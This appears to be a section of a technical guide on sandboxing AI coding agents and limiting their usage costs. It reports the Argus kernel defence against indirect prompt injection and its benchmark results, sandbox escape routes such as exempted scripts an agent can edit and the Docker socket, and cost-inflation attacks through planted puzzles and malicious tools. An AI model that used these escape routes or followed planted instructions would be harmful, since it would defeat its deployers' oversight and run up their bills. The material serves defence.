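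A sandbox lets an agent work with fewer interruptions, since a command that cannot do much harm needs no approval. When Anthropic added one to Claude Code, permission prompts fell by 84 per cent. The figure measures convenience, not how many attacks the sandbox stopped. Having fewer prompts may still improve security, because people who see fewer of them are less likely to approve them without reading.

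### A defence inside the kernel

Ordinary sandbox rules stay the same whatever the user asks for. In November 2026, Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, presented Argus, which derives its rules from the user's request. Argus uses eBPF, a Linux feature for attaching small checked programs to the kernel, so the agent's own software needs no changes. It works in four steps:

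1. Argus copies the request the user typed. A language model lists the files and hosts it names, and whether the user wants to read, change, delete or contact them. Ordinary software discards any entry that doesn't match the user's own words.
2. The eBPF programs watch every process the agent starts. Most reads, and writes inside the project, go ahead at once. The kernel pauses an attempt to send data, change files elsewhere or delete older files unless the request or the deployer's policy already permits it.
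3. Software outside the agent's reach checks the paused action in more detail. If its rules don't settle the matter, a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, judges whether the action fits the request, and must be at least 70 per cent confident to allow it.
4. If Argus refuses, it kills that process and any it started. The agent sees that the command failed and can try another way. After ten refusals, Argus ends the session.

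Argus also marks any process that reads a sensitive file, such as a store of keys, and carries the mark as data moves between files and processes. This resembles the labels in FIDES. Suppose a planted instruction makes an agent read a key, pack it into an archive and upload the archive to a site on the deployer's approved list. Each step might be allowed on its own, but Argus sends the upload to the language model for review because of the mark.

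The team built a benchmark of 126 attack scenarios in which an agent runs real shell commands. The scenarios fall into nine groups, including credential theft, poisoned web pages, misleading search results and attempts to shut Argus down. An attack counted as successful if it left its planned trace, such as a particular file, in any of five runs. The table leaves out the 15 attempts to shut Argus down. Alarms are the share of 43 harmless tasks in which Argus objected to something.

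| Model | Attacks succeed without Argus | With Argus | Alarms on harmless tasks | Tasks completed without Argus | With Argus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 44.1% | 0% | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% | 98.4% | 97.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% | 100% | 98.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0% | 0% | 96.8% | 96.8% |

The paper's figure for GPT-5.1 with Argus is 38.9 per cent, but this includes the shut-down attempts, while the figure without Argus does not. Combining the results for the separate groups gives 44.1 per cent on the same attacks.

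Argus worked best against attacks that had to do something unusual. It stopped all 15 attempts to make GPT-5.1 run an attacker's command, all of which had succeeded without it. It did much worse on attacks through files, web pages and search results, where the harmful steps look like ordinary work. More than half of those attacks still succeeded with every model except Opus 4.7. So even rules based on the user's request only partly solve the problem of actions that are permitted but harmful, and the language model that judges unclear cases is a probabilistic control.

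Argus runs outside the agent's processes, and no attack disabled it, but it detected only 50 of the 60 attempts across the four models. The evidence on attackers who adapt to its rules is limited to six scenarios. With Argus running, attacks succeeded in three of the six against each model except Opus 4.7. Without Argus, they succeeded in three against GPT-5.1, three against GLM-5.2 and two against Sonnet 4.6.

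Kashyap and colleagues also ran CaMeL with GPT-5.1. It stopped 54.8 per cent of the 126 attacks and completed 77.0 per cent of tasks, while Argus stopped 61.1 per cent and completed 98.2 per cent. CaMeL had stopped nearly all attacks in other tests, but one group of attacks in this test puts the malicious instruction in the user's own request, which CaMeL trusts by design. Argus also did badly on that group, where 14 of 15 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.1.

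Attaching Argus to an agent took 21.2 milliseconds on average. When Argus pauses an action, the delay can include waiting for a language model, but the paper gives no figure for this delay. Argus runs only on Linux. It follows one agent's processes, so it cannot trace data that passes to a separate agent.

### Installing packages

Code often needs software packages that the sandbox doesn't have, and downloading them requires network access. Codex in the cloud therefore works in two phases. First, a set-up script installs packages, using full internet access and any passwords it needs. OpenAI then removes the passwords, and the agent starts work offline. By the time the agent reads untrusted text, which may contain planted instructions, it has no access to the network or the passwords. But it also can't install a package if it discovers the need for it midway through the task.

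Users can instead let the agent reach only the domains on a list. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* offers a ready-made list of 71 sites that programmers commonly download from, including github.com and google.com. Anthropic gives github.com as an example of a domain broad enough to let data out, since anyone can have an account there. OpenAI also lets users block the kinds of web request that normally upload data, though data can still leave in the address of an ordinary request. GitHub's coding agent has a similar firewall, which is on by default and allows a list of download sites.

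ChatGPT has changed its approach more than once. In January 2026, Willison found that its container could install Python and JavaScript packages through a special proxy, while other outbound requests failed. By August the installations no longer worked, according to news.baeke.info. The bookkeeping company uses the same few packages every week to reconcile accounts, so it can install them when it builds the sandbox and leave the network off.

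### Exceptions and openings

Some ordinary tools do not work in a sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox blocks most database drivers because they do not use the proxy that all its network traffic must go through. It is also incompatible with Docker, a widely used container program. The bookkeeping company can avoid the database problem by having the harness export the figures to a file. Programmers often exempt the failing command from the sandbox instead, which lets it run with all of the user's access. If a user exempts a script in the project folder, Claude can edit the script and then run it outside the sandbox.

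When a command fails in Claude Code's sandbox, Claude may ask to run it again outside the sandbox. If the user has already approved all commands of that type, the retry needs no further approval. An administrator can disable these retries. Codex has an option, which OpenAI labels as dangerous, that removes the sandbox and all approvals. For its own staff, OpenAI permits only modes that keep the sandbox on, and requires approval before Codex contacts an unfamiliar domain.

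Each folder or local service that sandboxed code can reach is another possible way out of the sandbox. A folder may contain a symbolic link, a file that points to another location, so the software has to follow the link before checking whether access is allowed. Cowork lets users share a folder as read-only, or let Claude change files but not delete them. Local services can be worse. Docker accepts commands through a special file called a socket, and code that can write to this socket can start a container with access to the whole machine. A debugging program that accepts any connection from the same computer could also run commands for the sandboxed code.

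An attack from a malicious project can also take effect before the sandbox starts. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers reported three flaws in Claude Code that took effect before the user had agreed to trust a folder. In the simplest, Claude Code read the project's settings at start-up, and those settings could name a command to run automatically, so anyone who opened a malicious project ran the attacker's command before being asked whether to trust it. Claude Code now waits until the user has agreed before reading such settings.

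Stronger isolation can also hide attacks from security teams. Many companies install security software that monitors every program on an employee's computer, but it cannot monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators export logs afterwards but concedes that this does not replace live monitoring.

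## Limiting use and cost

A sandbox can stop a script after 60 seconds, but the loop that started the script runs outside the sandbox and can keep calling the model all night. If the bookkeeping company charges its clients a fixed monthly fee and pays the model's developer for every token, the company bears the cost of those extra calls.

An application has the weakness OWASP calls unbounded consumption if it allows excessive and uncontrolled use of its model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's summary of the 2026 entry. Attackers can then deny service to others by using up shared capacity, run up a bill the deployer cannot afford, or copy the model by sending it many queries and training another model on the answers. A limit that prevents one of these harms may do nothing to prevent another. A burst of a few seconds can deny service, while a bill may grow over a month. Copying requires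 many answers, but each can cost little and they can arrive slowly.

The entry rose from tenth place to sixth because OWASP shifted its focus from denial of service to cost. According to Invicti, attackers can now trigger very expensive computing while spending almost nothing. Lengthy reasoning, image or audio inputs, and chains of tool calls all raise the cost of a single request. OWASP therefore no longer considers it sufficient to limit the number of requests.

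### What a long task costs

Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Suppose the bookkeeping assistant starts a task with 20,000 tokens of context. Each step adds 5,000 more, of which the model writes 1,000 and a tool returns the rest. The harness sends the whole context again at every step, so step *i* has 20,000 + 5,000(*i* − 1) input tokens, and *N* steps have

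20,000*N* + 5,000 × *N*(*N* − 1)/2.

At Fable 5.2's prices, adding $0.04 of output per step, the total in dollars is

0.02*N*² + 0.18*N*.

A 50-step task costs $59 and a 100-step task costs $218, so doubling the number of steps multiplies the cost by 3.7. Part of the cost grows with the square of the number of steps because early tool results are billed again at every later step.

Prompt caching makes the repeats much cheaper. Anthropic charges $10 per million tokens to store text for five minutes and $0.20 per million to read it back. If the harness stores each new piece of context once and reads it back at every later step, the total becomes

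0.0005*N*² + 0.0925*N* + 0.147.

| Steps | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.20 | $0.24 |
| 10 | $3.80 | $1.12 |
| 50 | $59.00 | $6.02 |
| 100 | $218.00 | $14.40 |
| 196 | $803.60 | $37.49 |

In the last row, the context roughly fills the model's million-token window. With caching, the cost still grows with the square of the number of steps, but the squared term is 40 times smaller. It outweighs the other terms after about 187 steps, compared with 9 without caching. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had cut the price of cached reads by 75 per cent. At the old ratio of cached to uncached input prices, the 100-step task would cost about $30.

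Caching saves money only when requests arrive before the stored text expires. If every tool takes six minutes to respond, the text expires before each new request, and the operator pays to store the whole context again. Fifty steps then cost about $73, more than without caching. Anthropic also offers one-hour storage at a higher price, which would cut the cost of the same task to about $7.60.

### Limits on requests, tokens and steps

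The token bucket is a common way to limit requests per minute. Its "tokens" are permits, not pieces of text, so "credits" is a clearer word. Suppose each client firm has a bucket that holds ten credits and gains one every six seconds until it is full. Each request uses one credit, and the harness refuses requests while the bucket is empty. In *t* seconds, the harness accepts at most 10 + *t*/6 requests from a firm. A counter that resets every minute would be easier to write, but a firm could send ten requests just before the reset and ten more just after.

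If every request uses one credit, a $0.24 question counts the same as a $14.40 task, and ten requests could cost anywhere from $2.40 to $144. The harness can instead deduct credits in proportion to the tokens used or money spent, so that an expensive task empties the credit bucket sooner.

Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes separate limits on requests, input tokens and output tokens. On the lowest standard tier, a customer can send Anthropic's Fable models 500,000 input tokens a minute and receive 100,000 output tokens. That costs $8 a minute, or $11,520 a day, at Fable 5.2's prices. A separate monthly spending cap of $500 would stop use at that rate after about an hour. Cached reads don't count towards the input limit, but Anthropic charges for them. They make up 98 per cent of the input in the 100-step task, so a long agent loop may run up a bill without coming near the rate limit.

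| Limit | Harm it mainly reduces | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per minute | Denied service, copying | One very expensive request |
| Tokens per request | Bills, denied service | Many small requests |
| Steps per task | Bills | Many separate tasks |
| Parallel agents | Denied service, bills | One agent that runs for days |
| Spending per user and per tenant | Bills, copying | An attacker with many accounts |
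| Automatic cut-off | Bills | Money spent before it acts |

A per-request token limit should cover the input, the answer and any hidden reasoning. A step limit ends the loop after a fixed number of model calls. With caching, a 50-step limit would cap the cost of the example task at $6.02.

Agents that start other agents need a separate limit. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* advertises that the model can coordinate more than a thousand subagents. If a thousand subagents each ran the 50-step task, a single request would cost about $6,000 even with caching. The harness should charge the full amount to the user who made the request.

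An automatic cut-off works best if the harness checks the budget before each call. It can reserve the most the call could cost, refuse the call if the remaining budget doesn't cover that amount, and return the unused part afterwards. Without reservations, ten agents running in parallel could each pass the check when only one dollar is left and together spend ten dollars.

### Puzzles hidden in a document

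An attacker can raise the cost of one response by making the model do extra reasoning. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) planted puzzles in web pages and other documents that a model reads to answer a question. The model works through the puzzle in its hidden reasoning, then answers the user's question correctly, so the user sees little sign of the attack.

Three models used an average of 8,923 reasoning tokens on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad but 21,080 on an easier problem, a Sudoku, probably because a Sudoku has many small steps to check and redo. The main attack used Markov decision processes, which are planning puzzles with set probabilities and rewards. The planted text told the model to include the word "true" or "false" in its answer depending on the puzzle's result, so that the model would solve the puzzle without mentioning it.

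OpenAI's o1 normally used about 160 reasoning tokens per question on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. When researchers hid a puzzle in the input, it used 7,440, or 46 times as many, and still answered every question correctly. On FreshQA, another set of factual questions, the increase was 13-fold. The researchers also hid puzzles in skill files for coding agents. Reasoning rose 12.7-fold in OpenCode, 4.3-fold in Codex and 2.8-fold in Claude Code, and all the finished programs passed their tests.

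Newer models were no more resistant to the attack. Claude 3.7 used 1,710 reasoning tokens under attack, and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, used 3,900. Those 3,900 tokens cost about 20 cents, so to cause a serious loss, an attacker needs a page that many assistants read.

Three commercial and open-source attack detectors flagged none of the planted puzzles. Having another model paraphrase the document first removed most or all of the extra reasoning, but accuracy fell from 60 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent. Kumar and colleagues suggest setting the amount of reasoning based only on the user's question, since planted text could also lead the software to allow more. A hard limit on reasoning tokens would cap the cost, but a model that uses all its tokens on the puzzle may return no answer, and the deployer still pays for those tokens.

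### Agents that do not stop

Limiting the length of each response doesn't help if the cost is spread over many short ones. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a malicious tool server that leads an agent through a long chain of calls but still returns the correct final result. Across six models, the attack produced runs of more than 60,000 tokens and multiplied the cost of a query by up to 658. It also filled 35 to 74 per cent of the model server's key-value cache, which leaves less room for other customers.

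*OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated a similar attack in November, using a tool that returns accurate information. The attacker is a paying customer of a service that lets customers add their own tools. In one test, the customer asks the agent to create a chat channel and confirm that the staff directory has finished synchronising. The customer's tool reports the synchronisation status correctly, but the directory keeps receiving updates, so synchronisation never finishes. The agent creates the channel and then keeps checking the status.

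With Qwen3.8-27B, the number of tool calls in this task rose from 5 to 200, when the test's step limit ended the run. Claude Sonnet 5 stopped by itself after 26 calls, but in another test its requests to outside services rose from 29 to about 2,720. The bill grows less than those counts suggest, with total tokens rising by a median factor of 8.7 in a comparison limited to 40 turns. The directory updates were simulated, and the published results cover selected tasks.

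Five commercial and open-source scanners flagged none of 22 such tools, which is unsurprising because neither the tool nor the request is harmful on its own. When the tool checked only the updates that existed at the first call, the agent finished after 22 calls. The bookkeeping company could avoid the problem more cheaply by having ordinary software wait for a synchronisation to finish and then call the model once.

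*Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies a trusted search service that an attacker has taken over. The service returns a page padded with extra text and says there are more results on the next page. The harness keeps the padding in the context, so the deployer pays for it at every later step. Of 69 attacked sessions with known prices, 51 cost more than 10 cents, and the most expensive cost $3.40. No harmless session cost more than 2.5 cents.

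The team then combined limits on context size, sudden growth in the context, tool calls and spending. In replays, the combination stopped all 41 recorded attacks, and the growth limit usually triggered first, by the second or third turn. An attacker who knows the growth limit can stay just under it. In seven runs constructed to test the limits separately, the other limits took effect when the growth limit did not, and no run cost more than 10.5 cents. The team also read the code of 95 randomly chosen MCP projects. Only 17 had at least one of these limits, and only one limited cost.

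The harness can also shorten old tool results. On tasks that needed earlier results, agents finished 10 of 12 with one provider and 11 of 12 with another when ordinary software replaced those results with brief summaries. When it deleted them, agents finished 2 of 12 with each provider. Keeping the full results cost 21 to 36 per cent more than summarising or deleting them, depending on the provider and method. Shortening may save less or cost more when cached reads are as cheap as Fable 5.2's, because changing early text forces the harness to cache everything after it again.

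### Bills from stolen keys

The largest documented bills came from stolen or exposed keys. Techzine reports that in February 2026 somebody used a key belonging to three developers in Mexico to make $82,314 worth of requests to Google's Gemini in two days. The developers' usual bill was about $180 a month. They said Google had not offered to adjust the payment, Maruccia reports in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*.

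A budget may not stop spending, and a spending cap works only if the software that enforces it has an up-to-date total. Tom's Hardware describes a Google Cloud customer who had a $7 budget and a $1,400 spending cap but received a bill of about $18,000. An attacker had found the public address of an app he had published months earlier and sent it 60,000 requests. The budget alert arrived the next morning, after Google had charged his card A$10,000.

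Rate limits don't always prevent a large bill. In *Unexpected Gemini API Billing Spike*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer reports more than a billion unauthorised requests in about a month. The limits refused 99 per cent of them, and the remaining 1 per cent cost $6,909. Another post there, *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, comes from a family tyre shop in Brazil that usually paid $44 a month. On 10 June 2026 it lost $7,500 within an hour. The owner had created an unrestricted key in 2021 for a map on the shop's website. Enabling Gemini for a small internal app in late 2025 gave every unrestricted key in the same Google Cloud project access to Gemini.

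Limits in the bookkeeping company's harness would not have prevented any of these bills, because a thief with the key can call the provider directly. The company also needs a spending limit at the provider and keys that work only for the services it uses.

### When limits stop the wrong people

A low limit can interrupt legitimate tasks. Zhang and colleagues' moderate setting allowed five tool-using turns in a row, and it interrupted all 60 legitimate tasks of 8 to 12 steps. When they applied the step limit only if the context was also growing suspiciously, it interrupted none of them, though the spending limit still ended seven. The combined limits still stopped every recorded attack.

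In a separate test, a fixed budget of 10 cents stopped 9 of 24 tasks, each after the agent had completed nine of ten stages. A second version released up to 6 cents more as ordinary software verified progress, and the agent finished 22 tasks instead of 13. The team did not test a fixed budget of 16 cents, so the larger budget may explain the whole improvement.

For the furniture maker, a payment run that stops halfway is worse than a late answer, because the assistant may pay some bills twice if the clerk starts the run again. The harness should record each completed payment, warn the clerk before the budget runs out, and resume from the first unpaid bill.

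A shared limit can also turn a costly task into a denial of service. When a customer reaches Anthropic's monthly cap, it loses access until the next month unless Anthropic raises the limit. If the bookkeeping company sends every client's requests through one account, one runaway task could leave all 500 firms without an assistant. Separate limits for each firm prevent this, and limits for each user stop one clerk from using up a colleague's share.

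Equal shares would be too small, though. Dividing 500,000 input tokens a minute among 500 firms gives each firm 1,000, so a firm would wait 20 minutes to send the opening 20,000 tokens of one task. The company has to let busy firms borrow unused capacity, so several firms that are busy at the same time can still crowd out the rest. It can reserve some capacity for urgent work such as payment runs.

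Per-account limits don't stop someone who can open many accounts. A hundred free trials with $5 of use each cost the company $500. Anthropic starts new customers on lower limits and raises them as they build a history. The bookkeeping company could do the same, verify each business before giving it access, and set one combined spending limit for all trial accounts.

### Fewer tries for an attacker

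Usage limits also make prompt injection harder, because an attacker gets fewer attempts. If each attempt independently had the 0.135 per cent chance of succeeding implied by Opus 5's benchmark results, cutting 1,000 attempts to 20 would lower the chance of at least one success from 74 per cent to under 3 per cent. A bucket of ten credits would also block a cache-timing attack that needs 50 requests in a tenth of a second.

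When an attacker emails forged invoices to the furniture maker, the clerk's request causes the assistant to read them, so a limit on each user's requests doesn't count the attacker's attempts. The harness therefore needs to limit how many messages the assistant processes from each outside sender. It also needs a limit for all unknown senders combined, because an attacker can create new email addresses for free. Messages above either limit can wait for the clerk, though this will delay some genuine suppliers.
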